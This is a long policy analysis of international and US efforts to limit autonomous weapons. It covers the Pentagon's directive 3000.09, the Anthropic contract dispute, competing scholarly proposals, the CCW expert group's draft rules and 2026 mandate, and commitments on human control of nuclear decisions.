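The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every strike, though people often read it that way. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, notes that officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement that doesn't exist. The Congressional Research Service also says that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

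The directive requires two rounds of senior review for some weapons. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials review it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop the attack or seek an operator's input. The reviewers also require a legal review.

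| Type of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Defends crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, under supervision, by hitting objects | No |
| Defends drones or uncrewed vessels, under supervision, by hitting objects | No |
| Uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force on objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |
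| Mines | The directive does not apply |

Every exemption from senior approval for autonomous weapons covers only attacks on objects, so a weapon that chose people as targets would always need that approval or a waiver. The department therefore already treats attacks on people as a separate, more serious category. This would make a treaty based on the same distinction easier for it to understand, though not necessarily to accept.

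The directive also classifies a weapon as autonomous if any of its modes is autonomous. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Before approving a weapon for service, reviewers must see proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule for an army using such weapons, but it also requires American weapons to have the feature that makes compliance easiest to reverse, which matters to a foreign government worried about cheating.

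Whether a weapon needs senior review under the directive depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. An order to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as selecting a target. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be a hard case. If its operators' choice of a petrol station counted as selecting the target, an American weapon that worked the same way might need no senior review.

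It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. An army can easily accept a rule that it applies in secret and can waive, but such a rule gives a rival little reason to limit its own weapons.

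On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the danger to American and allied troops, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

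Outside experts also wanted changes, though not all the same ones. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending them to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when a separate weapon fires. The deadline was in early September, and there seems to be no public report that the department met it.

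Congress may put some of the rules into law, which would make them harder to drop. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement and responsibility. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what human judgement would involve. It would, however, require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. People outside the armed forces would therefore see those reports, even if other countries did not.

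### The 2023 declaration and its allies' versions

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It set out practices that the United States had decided to follow and hoped other states would adopt. One was to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Almost 50 states had endorsed it by the end of that year, but Russia and China had not.

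The declaration doesn't ban any weapon, has no legal force and provides no way to check compliance. For now, it contains little that armed forces had not already decided to do. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, thinks it could still help, because practices that influential states promote can become norms over time.

Other Western armed forces use similarly flexible language. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each army can decide for itself what is appropriate, and can change that standard if it is losing a war.

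### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses a weapon. Early in 2026 the US defence department asked the AI company Anthropic for "full, unrestricted access" to its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies for the department but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to run them.

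The department rejected these limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

Trump's June memorandum turned the department's position into general policy. It orders agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company can apparently still decline to sell, but once the armed forces depend on its model, it can't withdraw the model over a disagreement about safety.

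Human Rights Watch sees the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the dispute is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The department was not publicly known to be using Anthropic's Claude or any other leading AI model in autonomous weapons. Its directive already required it to test such weapons for reliability, so a model as unreliable as Amodei described should have failed those tests. The two sides seem to have disagreed at least as much about who should judge reliability as about whether unreliable weapons were acceptable.

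A supplier has some advantages over a foreign inspector. It knows its own model, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it may be able to see and stop some of what the customer is doing. For the same reasons, armed forces see the supplier as a danger in wartime. They can also buy from other suppliers, and the White House memorandum orders agencies to speed up buying advanced models from multiple vendors. One company's limit would hold only if its competitors imposed it too or its model was much better than theirs.

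A treaty also limits an army from outside, but it limits the army's rivals too, which a supplier cannot do. Anthropic could not promise that Chinese or Russian forces would keep AI models out of their own autonomous weapons, so from the department's point of view it was asking only one side for restraint.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject international limits on AI whichever way governments design them. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their argument is mainly about China:

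- American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not.
- China is behind in advanced models and in the chips to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up.
- Verification is impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon without any change that an inspector could see.

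They also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet and Russian violations of later treaties, and the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which spread nuclear knowledge that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. Instead of negotiating, they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. (A footnote discloses that the AI model Claude wrote most of the middle section, including the argument about verification.)

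Dodge and Hochberg use history selectively. The winners of the First World War imposed the Versailles limits on a defeated country, so those limits are weak evidence of what rivals will accept from each other. Their account also leaves out the bans that mostly held, such as the one on blinding lasers, and the naval treaties that capped battleships without inspections.

The export controls they favour are also a capability limit, one that the United States imposes without China's consent. They describe the controls as leaky: Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They treat these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, but they expect governments to stop the same leaks to make export controls work. An agreement would also have to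 deal with a member trying to conceal its activities, but China tries to evade export controls too.

The argument about verification is convincing against limits on AI models in general and against promises that a person will approve each strike. It is weak against a minimum distance between ships, which radar can check. The claim that China gains from any slowdown can also be used to support a deal, because if China is behind and wants one, the United States could ask for something in return.

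### Péczeli's guardrails

Péczeli, of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, wants arms control that manages competition in new technologies without trying to stop their development. States would put "guardrails" around the most destabilising applications, mostly those that could lead to nuclear war. They would use treaties where there is something to count, and informal commitments elsewhere, because these are quicker to agree and easier to adapt. But informal commitments usually come without verification, and states can easily drop them.

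Some of the proposals are specific. States could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia and China could agree to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites, including those that warn of missile attacks. If a satellite came closer than that, the country whose satellite it was approaching would have some time to react. The United States and Russia could also exchange ten-year plans for deploying missile defence interceptors and give three years' notice of changes.

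An army could accept most of this without giving up a weapon, but the approach restricts development more than Péczeli suggests. It includes a possible cap on hypersonic glide vehicles, which would limit a capability, and export controls to delay Russian and Chinese progress in military AI. Moscow and Beijing could reasonably conclude that the development Péczeli wants to protect is mostly American.

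Péczeli accepts that compliance with a promise not to hack nuclear command systems would be hard to verify, and would deter violations by threatening a response in kind. The threat might still deter an attack, but carrying it out would add to the danger that the promise was meant to reduce. Hacking these systems could make a government fear losing its weapons and launch them early, and a response in kind would put a second government in that position.

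Human Rights Watch's argument against regulation also applies to guardrails, because armies would keep acquiring weapons they might later misuse. Dodge and Hochberg would object that China will join only where it expects an advantage. Péczeli partly agrees, and thinks a broad proposal is very unlikely to succeed while Russia and China believe they can outcompete the United States.

Péczeli therefore suggests starting with weapons and practices that states have already decided to do without. The naval treaty of 1922 partly followed this pattern, because tight budgets had already limited shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan. Such agreements require states to give up little at first, but they can make it harder for a state to reverse its decision and can discourage others from adopting the same weapons or practices. The naval treaty also shifted competition to types of ship that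 it did not cap.

Apart from mines, armed forces have made little use of autonomous weapons that attack people, so these weapons look like a candidate for this approach. But the United States has not ruled them out. The 2023 directive allows a weapon that chooses people as its targets if senior officials approve it.

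## How draft rules for autonomous weapons combine the two designs

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons worked by consensus, so any of the 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, could block a clause. From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Several of the most important changes to the draft came in the last week.

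### The December 2025 draft, clause by clause

*Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). It covers any weapon that, together with its technology, can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons for which an operator set the type of target beforehand and weapons that only damage objects.

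The rest of the draft mixes limits on use and capability with duties of care. A duty of care requires a state to take precautions, such as testing, but doesn't forbid any weapon or attack.

| What the clause requires | Type of rule | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Never use systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL | Complete use ban | "prohibited in all circumstances" |
| Do not use a system if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited in the circumstances | Conditional use limit | "prohibited" |
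| Do not attack civilians or civilian objects | Conditional use limit | "prohibited" |
| Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL | Capability limit | "shall refrain" |
| Use systems only within IHL, with context-appropriate human judgement and control | Conditional use limit | "may only", "is needed" |
| Limit types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Conditional use limit | "should" |
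| Stop the system from changing its own mission, and make sure it can be switched off or disables itself | Capability limit on technical features | "should" |
| Review, test and train, and reduce bias | Duty of care | mostly "should" |
| Hold people accountable and investigate incidents | Duty of care | "must" and "should" |

In the draft rules, the word "prohibited" appears only in clauses about use, and much of what those clauses prohibit is already illegal. Attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon, so repeating the rule for autonomous weapons adds no new restriction. The practical limits on targets, time and area would restrict armies further, but these are only recommendations, which states "should" adopt.

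Most armies would give up little by accepting the limits on technical features. Few commanders want a weapon that can change its own mission by learning in flight. An off switch depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, but the draft also allows a weapon that disables itself.

### Targets, duration and area

The draft sets no maximum area or duration. An officer could let a munition search for ten minutes or ten hours, as long as the people responsible could still anticipate and control its effects. This flexibility is reasonable because a limit short enough for a drone searching near a village would be too short for a ship's missile defences, which may stay switched on for weeks. But without a numerical limit, outsiders would find it difficult to prove a breach.

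States also disagreed about whether the limits were compulsory. In the final week of talks, Canada said it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. The ICRC said that all of them were required, that they were already a bare minimum, and that they reflected what armed forces do with existing weapons. It also asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which was no longer in the working text.

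One clause in the December draft would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the clause would have ruled out using them to attack people, since soldiers are not objects. The ICRC understood it as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

Other things become lawful targets only because of how an army is using them at the time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon launched while the soldiers were aboard might arrive when the passengers were civilians. The risk is much lower with a tank, because tanks don't switch to civilian use.

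The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 no longer contained the clause. Keeping it would have given enemies a reason to hide ammunition in civilian trucks, though armies could still have attacked the trucks with weapons aimed by an operator.

### A ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully

The clause on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons was the draft's only ban on having an autonomous weapon. It applied to systems that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" and did not mention research or development.

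This clause would probably make states give up few, if any, of the weapons they want, because nearly any weapon has some lawful use. For example, a Ukrainian company reportedly sent quadcopters towards Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Such quadcopters would be plainly unlawful in a city, but their owner could argue that they were lawful on a stretch of front from which every civilian had fled.

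A stricter reading is possible, because even on a front with no civilians, such a drone might kill soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, and the law protects them too. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. But a weapon that carries this risk may still be capable of lawful use, which is presumably why the ICRC wants a separate ban on these weapons.

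The state that owns the weapon would also decide which reading was right, through its own legal review. Such reviews have restricted armies very little so far, and a government that wants a weapon is unlikely to conclude that using it would always be illegal.

Most earlier possession bans defined the banned weapon by physical features that outsiders could check. An inspector can measure a missile's range or test whether a mine explodes when someone steps on it. This clause defined the banned category only in legal terms, so two lawyers could disagree in good faith about the same drone. The clause might have had more effect on exports. A government buying a drone could have asked for evidence that its targeting worked, which would have given a manufacturer with a badly flawed product a reason to fix it before selling it.

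The clause also let states keep or acquire the forbidden systems to train their forces and develop countermeasures, but only in "the minimum quantity necessary", and they had to destroy them afterwards. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have a similar right. A limit on quantity makes sense for bomblets, because 50 of them are too few to decide a war. But the minimum quantity of software is one copy, which can equip every compatible drone an army owns. An army that kept forbidden targeting software to test its defences could therefore break the ban by installing it across its drones within hours. It would also struggle to prove that it had destroyed every copy once testing was over.

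On 3 September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed even this mild clause from the draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. At least by the chair's account, the dispute was about the legal force of the words, not about any particular weapon.

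### What the group adopted in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report significantly watered down and named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or areas of international law other than IHL. It also omits the July draft's requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch still thought it a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it defines the weapons, affirms that human control and judgement are necessary, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law.

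With the possession clause gone, the adopted text consists almost entirely of use limits and duties of care.

The draft defines autonomous weapons broadly. Just before the text was due for adoption, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. A naval gun with an autonomous setting therefore counts whenever a navy uses it. A manufacturer also can't avoid the rules by calling a drone's autonomous mode secondary, a loophole that the protocol on blinding lasers left open.

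States could accept a broad definition without giving up much, because the text doesn't forbid them to own anything it covers. If negotiators later attached a possession ban to the same definition, they would have to exempt missile defences and many other systems that armed forces already use.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of target and the system selects which members to hit, the system is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive draws a very similar line. The Zaporizhzhia drone is again a hard case, because lawyers could describe the propane tanks at one petrol station as either a specific group or a class.

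### From "human control" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In September the chair changed the phrase to "control and human judgment".

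Israel supported the change because it thought the older phrase implied that someone had to control the system continuously. Singapore raised a similar objection to another proposal, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Missiles can arrive within seconds, so defenders would not have time to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people have to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack.

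Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control. Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Italy later described the agreed text as allowing them to do so directly or indirectly. An officer who sets the area, time and type of target before launch can therefore exercise control over a drone that later picks its target alone. This makes the requirement acceptable to armies that expect jamming, but the final choice of target may then involve no person.

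A person who approves every target may not exercise much judgement either. The Lieber Institute article describes Israeli operators in Gaza who often spent about twenty seconds on each target recommended by the Lavender system. Lavender produced lists of people and an officer approved the strikes, so it probably would not count as an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition. The draft could therefore apply more rules to a gun that shoots down missiles than to software that helped select thousands of people to kill.

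The group also left open how states should review a weapon after modifying it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that France and the United States both named this as unfinished work at a preparatory meeting the following week. The December draft had asked for a new review whenever a change significantly affected targeting. For weapons that depend on software, the lack of such a rule may matter more than the loss of the possession clause, because a drone may be running a different program a few months after passing its legal review. The Pentagon already requires a new review after a substantial change, so an international rule would have added little to what the United States already does.

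### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. All others would face limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

For weapons that target people, the ICRC proposed that the expert group add a sentence prohibiting states "in all circumstances" from developing and using systems set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This combines a complete use ban with a capability limit. The wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine, and under the ICRC's definition a mine is an autonomous weapon. Finland, Lithuania and Poland, which plan to make mines again, would want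 to know whether the sentence covered mines. The answer might depend on whether a pressure fuse can "identify" a target, as the group's definition requires.

The ICRC gives three reasons for a ban. Sensors may fail to recognise civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify the weapons.

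The ban on development has a technical problem that the ban on use avoids. To spare civilians, a drone needs software that can recognise people, but the same software can find people to attack. The difference may be one line of code that tells the drone what to do after it recognises someone. If negotiators banned all such software, weapons would become more dangerous to bystanders. If they banned only the instruction to attack, a state could openly develop everything else and add that line in wartime. Under the ban on use, it would still be hard to prove what the software was told to do.

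Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for a similar pair of bans, one on weapons that target people "by design or in practice" and one on systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

### What the campaigners want

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, agree with most of this and differ from the ICRC mainly in emphasis. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on systems that target people and explicit references to human rights law, which would help to cover policing and border control. But in its statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it said these changes could wait for negotiations and urged states to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one.

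Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for a definition wide enough to cover more than the most extreme machines. It called for prohibitions and positive obligations that would "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control. Article 36, another campaign group, also considers a ban on antipersonnel systems critical, but it conceded in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that states were unlikely to settle the matter soon.

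The campaigners backed a text without the ban they cared about most, hoping to add it once formal negotiations began. The text then lost its possession clause and its references to development, and the negotiations did not begin in November. Insisting on a stronger text would probably not have worked any better, since Russia and the United States could have blocked that too.

### Where governments stand

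China's position has the widest gap between how it sounds and what it would restrict. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper that year defined such weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one, and any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition. To meet it, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations.

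In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Unacceptable weapons had much the same five features. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people kept control and could suspend them at any time. The ICRC's proposal also has two tiers, but its first tier would include any autonomous drone that targets soldiers, while China's would include almost no existing weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes the Chinese approach as a rhetorical commitment to human control that leaves ample room for interpretation. In September 2026 China welcomed the expert group's report and called for a next mandate that everyone could accept.

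The United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that no single standard could suit both a counter-drone gun and a munition loitering over a city. It also objects that fixed standards could hold back American forces against enemies who ignored those standards. After the report was adopted, it praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It then asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could build some confidence, but each state would choose what to reveal.

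Russia told the same preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to people the law protects. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

Some other governments with growing arms industries are also wary. India wanted continued deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye, whose Kargu-2 drone was at the centre of the dispute over Libya, said the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. It also put on record that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. The December draft contained no inspections, but this reservation suggests that Türkiye would probably oppose them.

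Far more states support a treaty. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the last one had left open, and South Africa also asked for a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments. That combination could help with software, because states could use the treaty to ban attacks on people and leave details that go out of date quickly, such as testing methods, to a document that is easier to revise.

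The size of this majority depends on what states are asked to support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW members with a vote. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of any size could not settle the matter there.

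### The November 2026 mandate

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, held about every five years, to decide what to do with the report. Several proposals were already circulating.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries from different regions | 25 days of negotiations | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
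| United States | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years | "International instrument", legal force undecided |

As the conference opened, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). The talks ran past their deadline into early Saturday. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that members settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*). Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the lack of a mandate for formal negotiations to Russia.

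Thöni said the next two years should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. This approach keeps the two-tier structure but leaves undecided what belongs in the first tier. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate set no clear path to a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) likewise described the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment.

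The legal force of the draft rules is undecided, and this matters most for the clauses that would create new obligations. Existing law forbids attacking civilians and using indiscriminate weapons, whatever form the new instrument takes. A ban on targeting people, compulsory limits on area and duration, and a ban on possession would all be new. If these were in a non-binding document, a state could drop them without breaking any law.

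Members choose which CCW protocols to join, so Russia could have let others negotiate one and then stayed out, as with any treaty. Russia can also keep the others from adopting a protocol within the CCW by withholding consensus. They could still write a treaty elsewhere, as campaigners and governments did with landmines. South Africa wants negotiations but has warned that this would split the discussion and leave out states with different security interests. The landmine treaty had that weakness, but it gave its members a far stronger rule than the CCW ever had.

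### Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions

The CCW deals only with conventional weapons, so the Geneva rules would not cover software that helps a government decide whether to launch a nuclear missile. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is an unusual conditional use limit because it restricts only who or what may make the decision, not either country's arsenal or targets.

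The two leaders set up no way to check compliance, and it is hard to see how they could have without opening their command systems to each other. But their statement probably doesn't depend much on reciprocity. A president has little to gain from letting a program start a nuclear war, even if the other side allows it, and both governments could make the promise without changing any known practice.

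The wording is also narrower than an earlier commitment by the United States, Britain and France, which promised in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. It would allow software to interpret radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a leader gave the order. A leader with ten minutes to decide and no other source of information might simply follow the recommendation.

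Some governments have since repeated or extended the idea. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to take positive action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Unlike the Lima statement, this policy applies to the steps after a president's decision, and American officials answer to Congress for it. At the UN in October 2026, India called for human control over nuclear decisions. Rivals can read these commitments, but they still have to guess how much leaders will rely on software when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.
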